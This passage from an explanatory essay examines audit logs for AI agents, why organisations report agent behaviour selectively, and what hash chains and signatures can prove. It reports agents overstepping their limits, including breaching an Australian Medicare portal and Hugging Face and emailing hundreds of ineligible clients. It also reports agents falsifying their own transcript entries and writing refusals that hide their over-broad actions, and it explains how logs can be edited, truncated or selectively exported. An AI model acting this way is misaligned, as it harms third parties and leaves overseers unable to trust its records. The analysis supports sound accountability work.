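| Anthropic: audit log export | Previous 180 days | The same events are available through the Compliance API |

Retention rules can remove content without leaving a record of the deletion. When a chat reaches the end of its retention period, Anthropic deletes it, but the activity feed doesn't show the deletion, according to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*. The feed does record when an administrator changes the retention period. If a company shortened the period a week after a complaint, an auditor could see the change and ask about it. But transcripts older than the new limit would become unavailable immediately, and lengthening the period again would not restore them, so the auditor would have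 no way to find out what the company had lost.

A provider can also remove a field from records it has already collected. As of 24 September 2026, Anthropic's activity feed no longer returns file names, even for events recorded before that date. Customers can use a file's identifier to look up its name until the file is deleted. After that, the feed can show that an employee uploaded a file, but not what it was called. The remaining entry resembles a faulty Copilot entry, except that Anthropic has documented the change.

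### What is reviewed

Anthropic's *Visibility*, a training lesson for administrators, warns that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control". It recommends sending the records to a team that already reviews security logs and naming the person responsible. Voroshilov's study of the small asset manager suggests that reading the wrong records may not help much either.

The agent, based on a DeepSeek model, chose recipients for its quarterly updates from 415 contact records. Only 14 contacts were eligible, because recipients had to be current clients, count as professional investors and have agreed to marketing. In one group of fifteen runs, the agent's instructions listed these three conditions. In another fifteen, the agent was told only that it helped with client communications and reporting. In both groups, the manager complained six times about the low number of recipients but never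 gave permission to break a rule. The agent emailed ineligible people in four of the fifteen runs with written conditions and in thirteen of the fifteen without them. (The abstract compares thirteen with two, but the two comes from runs with only three complaints.) In the run with the most recipients, it emailed 220 people, 206 of whom were ineligible.

A compliance officer who read those 220 emails would have found nothing wrong with their text. The returns and benchmark comparisons were correct, and each message was suitable for a client entitled to receive it. To see the problem, the officer would have had to compare the recipients with the eligibility rules.

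The firm would have had no record of the agent's searches either. Voroshilov reports that the agent assembled and then discarded 219 ineligible contacts, which "existed only in a transcript nobody retained". If a regulator had asked what the agent had done, the firm could have produced only a folder of sent emails. The research software logged every tool call, so the missing records reflect Voroshilov's assumption about what a small firm would keep, not a measurement of what such firms do keep. The assumption is plausible for a company with no security staff and a compliance consultant who comes in two days a month.

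Voroshilov then added four controls: a written purpose, limits on the contact search, a check before each email, and a log comparing what the agent was authorised to do with what it did. With all four in place, the agent sent no ineligible emails in fifteen runs. Voroshilov reports that the log changed no outcome, as one would expect of a component that only records. But the results cannot isolate the log's effect, because every version with any of the controls included the log and no version used it alone.

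Voroshilov nevertheless expects licensed firms to value the log most, because it would let them show a regulator that the agent had refused improper requests. This is a fair argument for keeping a log, but Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance and was the only person to score the runs. All the tests of the controls used one model.

### What is disclosed

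An outsider usually receives an export of search results. A company can search Anthropic's activity feed by person, type of event and period, so the selection can mislead even if every entry is accurate. The Compliance API returns no total count, and no checksum to help the recipient detect missing or altered entries.

Anthropic recommends that companies store the search terms, time and number of records for each export, along with a fingerprint of each record. An auditor with these details can see how the company narrowed the search and, with access to the system, can rerun it. The feed also records each use of the Compliance API, including the time and the access key. If a company ran five exports but supplied only one, those entries would give the auditor a reason to ask about the other four.

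Entries can also go missing from an export by accident. New events normally become searchable within a minute. If a company downloads the feed every hour, an event from 9:59 may become searchable only after the download for 9:00 to 10:00 has finished. The next download covers only events from 10:00 onward, so it will not include that event either. Anthropic therefore advises customers to overlap the download periods or search earlier ones again.

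A company that hands over all its logs may still disclose an incomplete record. For example, a bank could have given a court its full Copilot log in autumn 2025 in good faith, without knowing that entries from before the fix might lack file names. It would have had to learn about the fault from Korman's post or the press. A log with the file names restored also has a drawback for the bank, because opposing lawyers could demand the files it lists, as Office 365 for IT Pros points out.

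### What the agent says it did

Employees who don't have time to read a log may rely on the agent's closing report, which usually mentions only a small share of its actions. The report can also be wrong without any attempt to mislead. In an early version of Voroshilov's simulation, the contact search ignored misspelled field names, so a search meant to return only some contacts could return all 415 without an error message. A closing report that mentioned the filter would have described the agent's request accurately but misstated the result. Voroshilov discarded the affected pilot runs and did not measure what the agent reported in them. A log of the search and its result would have revealed the mistake by showing that a filtered search had returned the entire database.

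An agent's writing during a run can also make it look better than its actions do. Voroshilov collected 108 passages, from thirty runs, in which the agent refused to treat doubtful contacts as eligible. One cited Hong Kong's privacy law by name. In what appear to be the same thirty runs, the agent made at least one overly broad search every time. Voroshilov treats the passages as evidence of the agent's behaviour, not of the reasoning behind it. An operator who wanted its agent to look careful could quote these genuine refusals at length and leave out the searches.

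## Why might an organisation report its agents' behaviour selectively?

An operator that quotes its agent's refusals but omits the agent's searches must expect to benefit. The same is true of the company in the misdirected email case if it shows the approved message but withholds the blocked first attempt.

### Motives

The most obvious motive is liability. The blocked attempt would help a claimant argue that the company had a warning and let the agent carry on. Authorities may also investigate. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June 2026, Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether a crime had occurred, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company that expects such an inquiry has a reason to hand over less than it could.

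A company can also lose customers by publishing incident reports. A buyer who finds six published incidents for one vendor and none for another may choose the vendor with none, even if its agents behaved worse. Companies may also worry that disclosure will lead to regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the taskforce's findings will inform Australia's planned AI legislation, so one disclosed incident may contribute to rules for the whole industry.

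Concern for a company's reputation can even affect the people who investigate it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examines an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR says the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

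These are all motives of the company as a whole, but an individual exports the log. In Voroshilov's simulation of the Hong Kong asset management firm, a manager kept pressing the agent to reach more clients. In a real firm, the compliance officer might have to ask that manager for the agent's records. The manager would be better off if nobody found the problem, even though the firm would benefit from finding it early.

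### Innocent reasons for silence

A company may also say nothing because it doesn't yet know what its agents did. Logs of agents' runs are long, and nobody reads most of them. The first account of a problem is often wrong, which is a fair reason to wait before reporting it. METR's investigators at first mistook one agent's name for the name of a project phase, and realised their mistake only on their third visit to OpenAI's offices.

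Confidentiality can justify leaving details out of a report. The log of the misdirected email may contain other customers' details, which the company would disclose by showing the log to the complainant. Security can justify delay, because a public description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. When OpenAI found in early July that its agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, it reported the flaw to the program's developer, JFrog, as is standard practice in computer security.

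The victim of an incident sometimes wants to keep it quiet too. In the Australian case, the security chief of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, wrote in a text message that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. The message appears in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents that the government tabled in parliament.

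Legal privilege can make selective reporting easier. OpenAI names outside counsel, and experts retained to assist counsel, as key partners in its response to the Hugging Face attack. Companies often hire experts through their lawyers because privilege may then let them withhold the experts' findings from a legal opponent. The arrangement is routine and does not prove an intent to conceal, but it can keep embarrassing findings private as well as confidential ones.

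An outsider observes the same silence in all these cases, and has to decide what to make of it.

### Why silence can look like bad news

Two economics papers, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), study selective disclosure by sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. These sellers can withhold information but can't lie, and buyers know this. Neither paper is about AI, so what follows extends their argument to agents' records by analogy.

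Suppose every firm has a record of its agent's conduct that it cannot forge and can show for free. The record gives the conduct a score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would assume the average score, 50, so every firm above 50 would gain by showing its record. The average among the silent firms would then fall to 25, and those between 25 and 50 would do better by showing theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a firm with a score of zero has nothing to gain from disclosure. Nobody has to compel the firms to disclose, because buyers assume the worst of those that stay silent.

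The process stops early if disclosure has drawbacks for the firm. Suppose showing its record loses a firm the equivalent of 5 points, through lawyers' time or lost confidentiality. A firm that scores 10 then gets 10 − 5 = 5 by disclosing. If all firms below 10 stay silent, buyers assume each has the group's average score, which is also 5. The firm with 10 therefore gains nothing by disclosing, and those below it would lose.

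### When the firm may have no record

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the assumption that outsiders know the manager has something to disclose. Outsiders may likewise not know whether a firm has records of what its agents did. A firm whose agent ran in a product without audit logs can truthfully say it has no record, so a firm with an unfavourable record can stay silent and hope people assume it has none.

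Let p be the probability that a firm has a record, and keep the uniform scores and the free disclosure. A firm without a record cannot prove that it has none. Firms with a record stay silent if their score is below some threshold t, so the silent firms fall into two groups:

- a fraction 1 − p of all firms, which have no record and an average score of 50
- a fraction p × t/100 of all firms, which have a record below t and an average score of t/2

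Buyers can't tell the groups apart and value every silent firm at the average of both. At the threshold, a firm must be indifferent between showing its score of t and receiving that average:

t = [50(1 − p) + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t/100]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

p·t² + 200(1 − p)·t − 10,000(1 − p) = 0,

and the positive solution is t = 100√(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)).

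| Probability p that a record exists | Threshold t | Firms in 100 that hide a record | Firms in 100 that have none | Share of silent firms that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 21 | 50 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24.0 | 22 | 10 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 9 | 1 | 90% |

In this model, continuous automatic logging raises p, the probability that a firm has records. As fewer firms lack records, "We have no record" becomes a less believable excuse. When half of all firms lack records, a firm with a score of 40 can stay silent and pass for one of them. When only one in a hundred lacks records, the same firm does better by disclosing its score, and nine in ten of the firms that stay silent are withholding records.

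The improvement is slow. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves about as many firms hiding a record, because many more firms have one to hide, although the hidden records are worse on average. The threshold depends on the square root of 1 − p, so lowering it from 24.0 to 9.1 requires cutting the share of firms without a record from one in ten to one in a hundred. The last few gaps in a logging system therefore matter more than their number suggests.

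### Where the model fits agents badly

The calculation assumes that the record is genuine, that the firm shows all of it or none, and that buyers know p and understand the scores. It also assumes that whether a record exists is unrelated to how the agent behaved. Most of these assumptions hold less well for agents' records.

A log has thousands of entries, and a firm can show only the flattering ones. If buyers knew how many entries there were, they could treat each missing one as bad news, and unravelling would work entry by entry. They can't do this when an export gives no total count. Whether a record exists may also depend on the conduct it would have covered. If administrators switch recording off before risky runs, firms without records are worse than average, and buyers who value them at 50 are overvaluing them.

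More important, p is the probability that the people who decide on disclosure have the information, not merely that a log contains it. Suppose a log captures 99 per cent of agents' conduct but staff find the relevant part only half the time. The effective p is then 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5, and the threshold returns to 41.5. On these numbers, a log that nobody reads does almost nothing to encourage disclosure, though a court or regulator could still demand it later. The model also leaves out the resulting temptation for a firm not to examine its logs, so that it can honestly say it knows of no incident.

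Finally, unravelling happens only when people expect the company to disclose something. A buyer who asks a vendor for its incident log can draw conclusions from a refusal. But if nobody outside the company suspects that an agent got into a government server, nobody notices that the company has not mentioned it.

### Four disclosures in 2026

In 2026, several AI developers had to decide what to say about agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests or training. Unlike typical operators, these companies build the models themselves and store far more about each run than most of their customers could, so they could not easily blame an omission on missing records. Their decisions are therefore better evidence of the other reasons an organisation might not report what its agents did.

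*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced breaches dating back to April. Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that one of its models had got into real companies' systems during a security test. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from the Ukrainian site bzh.life, dates that test to May.

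| Event | When it happened | When the company learned | When it told others | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | The agency on 10 September | OpenAI's own review; the prime minister later told the public |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, then an alert at OpenAI on 19 July |
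| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | – | The public on 30 July | OpenAI's admission nine days earlier, with no known link |
| Google model enters companies' systems | May | – | The public in September | A press report |

The middle column matters more than the last, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Outsiders spoke first in two of the four cases, which is a reason for suspicion, but without a date of discovery nobody can tell how much of Anthropic's three months or Google's four passed before the company knew what had happened. In Google's case a press report came first, which could mean that the company was still investigating or that it had decided to keep quiet.

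### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicine got into the statistics portal on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI told Services Australia 84 days later. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". So OpenAI may have been unaware of the incident for up to 55 days, but it knew for at least 29 days before telling Services Australia.

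In the first period, OpenAI failed to examine its records rather than refusing to share them. It must have had usable records from June, since it reconstructed the incident from them in August, but no person or software had looked at them before then. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays OpenAI's statements and press reports, says the company reviewed them only after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the June records might have gone unread for much longer.

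ITPro reports that OpenAI said it had spent the remaining 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI later said it had meant to finish investigating before giving the agencies a full report, and conceded that it should have passed on its early findings. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted to him that the company's protocols were not good enough.

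The need to investigate explains why OpenAI did not publish a full account in August, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the portal's owner heard nothing. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and anyone else could have found it during those four weeks. Security is a reason both to keep such a flaw from the public and to tell the owner at once. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, the day it confirmed the flaw.

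OpenAI added to the delay by emailing an inbox that the agency keeps for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The agency then rated the incident "low impact", and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it until nine days after the email. This doesn't excuse OpenAI, but it shows how easily a delay can happen without anyone intending it.

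On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six incident reports. As Tom's Hardware points out, the post did not appear to mention the Australian breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least a month. This apparent omission is the closest thing to selective reporting in this case. A possible explanation is that the framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", while the six reports came from faster tracks. Under the framework, OpenAI would publish an initial notice of a slow-track case "as soon as possible".

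A rule of this kind is defensible because an affected agency needs time to repair its systems. It also means that incidents with real victims are published last, which is convenient for the company reporting them. OpenAI published the rule when it already knew of a case that the rule would delay, and a capture policy written in the same situation would also be suspect. It is not known whether anyone at OpenAI had the Australian case in mind when drafting the rule. On 18 September, a staff member in the office of the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, noticed the six reports and asked whether OpenAI would soon publish the breach too. At that point, the Australian side was at least as keen as OpenAI to control the timing.

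The delay is well documented, and OpenAI has conceded part of it, but there is no proof that OpenAI delayed in its own interest. OpenAI's email described the access in some detail and offered supporting evidence. To test whether this account was complete, the agency's security team checked its own server logs for anything else the agent had done. OpenAI could not influence this check.

### Hugging Face and the alerts beforehand

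Events moved much faster in July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

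OpenAI published one day after the discovery, which is quick whatever the motive, and is also what the theory of disclosure would predict. Hugging Face had announced a break-in and was looking for the culprit, and its investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. Silence would probably have delayed exposure only briefly. In the Australian case, by contrast, nobody was looking for a culprit.

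The week between the attack and its discovery is harder to defend, and so are the weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
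- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that someone had taken over the package store with administrator rights. They shut it down and rebuilt it.
- On 7 July, tests of the models' hacking skills resumed.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's importance at the time. In the model's terms, the record existed and some employees had read parts of it, but the people who could have stopped the tests or warned others did not have the information. More logging would therefore have changed little. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

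These embarrassing dates come from OpenAI's own report, which counts against the idea that OpenAI published only what suited it. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report omits the prompt OpenAI's researchers used to set the agents their task, and that OpenAI did not answer a question about this. METR describes the gist of the instructions, which was that agents should use one specified weakness and would fail if they used any other route, but readers can't check the wording. Forlini also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

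### What the outside investigators could see

Outsiders also contributed to the account. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spend six days in its offices. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The result shows that outsiders can learn a lot from a company's records, but that what they learn depends heavily on who selects those records.

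OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigation's scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, the agents' use of message boards in May and their activity inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

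On the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' runs and a partial copy of the messages between agents. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and a copy of the main message board, much of it late on the last day. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internet address.

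To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that had written it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. METR traced only three of these, and OpenAI traced six in a more thorough search. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced a quarter. Allowing for matches the search missed, the 285 or so transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

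METR had already proposed a wider set of data on 3 August, but offered to proceed without it if the report could state the gap. OpenAI took that option because collecting the data would take time. On 12 August, however, OpenAI shared the results of its own test and invited the investigators back to look at a more complete set. This time it selected transcripts using a simple search, which METR could inspect, for all ExploitGym runs from the relevant week that mentioned the message board. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. When METR repeated its test, it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of nearly all the rest. It estimates that the final set covers a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

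The extra records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, affecting about 7 per cent of the final set. A report based on the first 285 transcripts would have missed this, even though every transcript in it was genuine. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the early set to mislead. A keyword search is a natural way to start, and OpenAI itself supplied the figures that showed the search's limits. But the episode shows that an honest selection can miss important behaviour, and a dishonest one would have looked much the same to outsiders until someone measured what was missing.

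In July, METR set out what it considers proper access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises METR's list, which is useful for comparison.

| Access that METR considers necessary | Access that it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
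| Interviews with staff | In-depth talks with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said it had blocked access to the internal model, even for its own researchers. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they relied on the company's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, and saw no evidence to the contrary. The transcripts didn't show when individual actions happened, so METR had to reconstruct the times. Some agents had gained administrator rights by the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so METR couldn't rule out that agents had deleted messages before then, though it thinks this unlikely.

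Another weakness was that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read. METR says it can't rule out that the model gave a misleading picture. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called this unacceptable if models might really be scheming together. Another commenter agreed that the restrictions were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

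OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report. METR could describe the scope of its work freely, and its report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard because it tells readers whether METR objected, but they still can't judge the removed material for themselves. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, but METR did not see it before publication and was not asked to confirm it, so neither report is a check on the other.

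METR could measure the gap in the transcripts only because it could compare them with a second collection, the message board. OpenAI supplied both. If it had supplied only the transcripts, the investigators would have had no way to tell that those 285 accounts left out more than two thirds of the attack.

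## What do hash chains and signatures prove about a log?

In some of the transcripts that METR examined at OpenAI, agents had falsified entries. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have designed logs in which later changes leave a trace. These methods work well for detecting rewritten entries, but they can't detect an action that nobody recorded.

### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whatever the input. Changing one character of the input changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers an entry together with the fingerprint before it:

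h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is the hash function, and h(0) is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Suppose the log of the misdirected email has three entries. The fingerprints below are invented and have only four characters each.

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads customer record | H(0000, entry 1) = a41f |
| 2 | Policy check blocks first email | H(a41f, entry 2) = 7c09 |
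| 3 | Agent sends approved email | H(7c09, entry 3) = e2d8 |

After the complaint, an employee changes "blocks" to "allows" in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets, say, 15b3 where the log has 7c09. If the employee also replaces 7c09 with 15b3, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because its hash, e2d8, was computed from 7c09.

Deleting entry 3 causes no mismatch, because no later entry depends on it. A more careful employee could also edit entry 2 and recompute both fingerprints that follow. The hash function is public and needs no secret key, so this takes a fraction of a second and produces a valid chain for a different history.

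An auditor can detect both tricks if the operator has already sent it a checkpoint with the number of entries, 3, and the latest fingerprint, e2d8. The shortened log has only two entries, and the recomputed chain ends in a different fingerprint. The checkpoint takes up only a few dozen bytes and reveals nothing about the customer.

*Agent Flight Recorder* reports the same pattern in tests on a simulated log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested and missed them at the last entry. It exposed none of the ten forks, which are second versions of a log that share its beginning and then diverge. Once the system stored fingerprints outside the log, it caught every fork. The nine-in-ten figure depends on which positions the testers chose. It is not a rate to expect in practice, because an intruder usually wants to remove the newest entries,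 where the chain is weakest.

A chain can break without tampering. The documentation of *waxseal*, an open-source logging package, describes a company that started computing its fingerprints from additional fields without recording which entries used the old set. Every old entry then failed verification. Even reordering the fields of an entry changes its fingerprint, so logging software has to convert each entry to a fixed format before hashing it.

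### Signatures and timestamps

Anyone can compute a hash chain, so identifying its writer takes a digital signature. The holder of a secret key signs the latest fingerprint, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A holder who signs e2d8 vouches for all three entries, because e2d8 depends on all of them.

An outsider without the key can't sign a recomputed chain, but the operator can. A signature therefore protects the log from tampering by outsiders more than from tampering by the operator. Rewriting a signed log is still risky for the operator. If it signs one three-entry log in March and a different three-entry log in May, anyone who holds both signatures can prove that it rewrote the log.

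To help date a record, the operator can send its fingerprint to a timestamping authority, which signs it together with the current time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) states that such a commitment proves that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time. It doesn't prove when the operator wrote the record, so the operator could have made up an entry on 9 March, dated it 4 March and had it timestamped on 10 March.

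### Protecting old entries from a later intruder

A signing key on the logging machine is available to whoever takes over the machine, and with it an intruder can sign a false history of the weeks before the break-in. Forward-secure logs prevent this by changing the key after every entry. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, a paper whose first version dates to 1998, worked on the underlying theory. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, combined the idea with a hash chain. An earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps:

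1. The logging machine shares a secret starting key, A(0), with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key, A(j), to compute an authentication code for the latest fingerprint.
3. It then computes the next key, A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and erases A(j).

An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Since nobody can run the hash function backwards, the intruder can't forge codes for the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still has A(0), so it can derive every key and check every code.

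This doesn't protect entries written after the break-in, because the machine then writes whatever the intruder wants. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Kelsey warned that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". This is a serious limitation if the operator might later want to change its own log, because it could keep a copy of A(0) instead of erasing it, and the log would look exactly the same.

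The intruder can also cut off the most recent entries, which are the ones most likely to show the break-in. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik found this weakness in the Bellare–Yee and Schneier–Kelsey schemes and in Holt's public-key version, *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005), which lets someone check a log without being able to write one. In all three, the checker doesn't know how many entries to expect. Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a closing entry and erase its last key. This protects a finished log, but the log of an agent that runs for months stays open nearly all that time. Ma and Tsudik instead combine every entry's code into a single running code and erase the separate ones, so an intruder can't recover the valid code for a shorter log.

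### Checking one entry among a million

To check a single email in a plain hash chain, an auditor has to process everything between its entry and a later checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that this could take 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events. Their system arranges the fingerprints in a tree and needs 3 kilobytes.

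With eight entries, the logger hashes each entry, then hashes the eight fingerprints in pairs to get four, hashes those in pairs to get two, and combines the two into one root, which is the checkpoint. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and three fingerprints: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 combined, and one for entries 5 to 8 combined. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the checkpoint.

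Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to an inclusion proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

The tree can also prove that Friday's log contains everything in Monday's, unchanged and in the same order. An auditor who kept only Monday's root can check this without rereading the log. Crosby and Wallach also show how an operator can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. This would help with retention limits like Anthropic's, which remove chats without recording the deletion. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, which is ample for most companies' agents.

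None of this prevents an operator from keeping two logs, one for the customer and one for the regulator, since each log passes every test on its own. The customer and the regulator will discover this only if they compare roots. Crosby and Wallach therefore want either whoever submits an event to send the resulting root to auditors immediately, or the logger to publish its roots. They also point out that tampering goes undetected unless someone audits the log.

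### Recent systems for agents

The newer systems apply this cryptography to tool calls, and two of them use a public blockchain instead of an auditor's files. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain, so no single party can easily alter past entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* groups entries into batches, builds a hash tree over each batch and puts the tree's root on the blockchain. Each root also covers the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a detectable gap. The contents of the entries stay with the operator.

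In the simulated runs, full protection brought the median recording time to about 48 microseconds per entry, which is negligible compared with the time a tool call takes. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per entry. How often to record a root on the blockchain is a more important choice, because the operator or an intruder can still rewrite anything logged since the last root. The costs below are for one entry per second and combine measured blockchain use with assumed fees.

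| Entries per root | Longest unprotected period | Cost of 100,000 entries on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

*Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a blockchain only for disputes between parties who have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. A company and its regular auditor can use a timestamping authority instead, which is simpler and probably cheaper. Most companies are in that position, so the blockchain is the least important part of the design. It also leaves room for selective reporting, because an operator could record roots for two different logs under two identities and later present the more flattering log. To prevent this, the operator has to announce beforehand which identity is the real one.

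Brömme's proposal includes no measurements, but it explains more clearly what can go wrong before a record is sealed. Faulty or compromised logging software could suppress a real message and seal a harmless substitute, which would then pass every later verification. In the Hugging Face attack, early sealing would have exposed agents that edited transcript entries already written, but not a tool call that was fake when it entered the transcript. Brömme also warns that the order of fingerprints on a blockchain may reflect fees and delays, so a separate component has to number the events.

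The open-source package halo-record logs tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain, without using a blockchain. Zorz (2026) reports in *Halo-record* that the package's developer, Brian Kuan, wants vendors to give customers a log they can check without a key or an account. An outside witness periodically stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. Without a witness, a vendor could delete embarrassing records and recompute the rest of the chain. Kuan plans to fund the project by running a witness service, and says adopters so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

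### The argument from two worlds

According to its own page, *halo-record* needs a witness to establish completeness, and it provides a command that returns a "completeness verdict". The witness can expose the deletion of records if it received their fingerprint before they were deleted. The same page states that the witness can't detect when an operator never writes a record. Zhao and colleagues prove that no other seal can detect this either.

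In their model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action but never records one that didn't happen. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records. A world is one possible history of the period, including all its records. An auditor applies a decision rule to some of a world's records to label a claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if applying it never labels a false claim as supported or a true one as contradicted.

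Suppose an auditor is checking the claim that every outside email in March had a valid grant. In World 1, the agent sent emails a and b, both with grants. In World 2, it also sent email c without a grant and left it out of the log. The auditor has only the agent's log, which contains a and b in both worlds.

**Lemma 1.** If a claim is true in one world and false in another, and a sound rule receives the same records in both, the rule must return "undecidable" in both.

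*Proof.* The same records produce the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1.

**Corollary 1.** Suppose that in every world one more forbidden action could have occurred without changing the independent records that the rule reads. Then a sound rule never returns "supported".

*Proof.* If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, adding a forbidden action that the audited party leaves out of its log would make it false without changing the records, so Lemma 1 applies.

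**Corollary 3.** Under the same condition, signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the audited party's entries can't justify "supported".

*Proof.* The signed entries and the checkpoint made from them are the same whether or not email c is left out, so they verify in both worlds and Corollary 1 applies.

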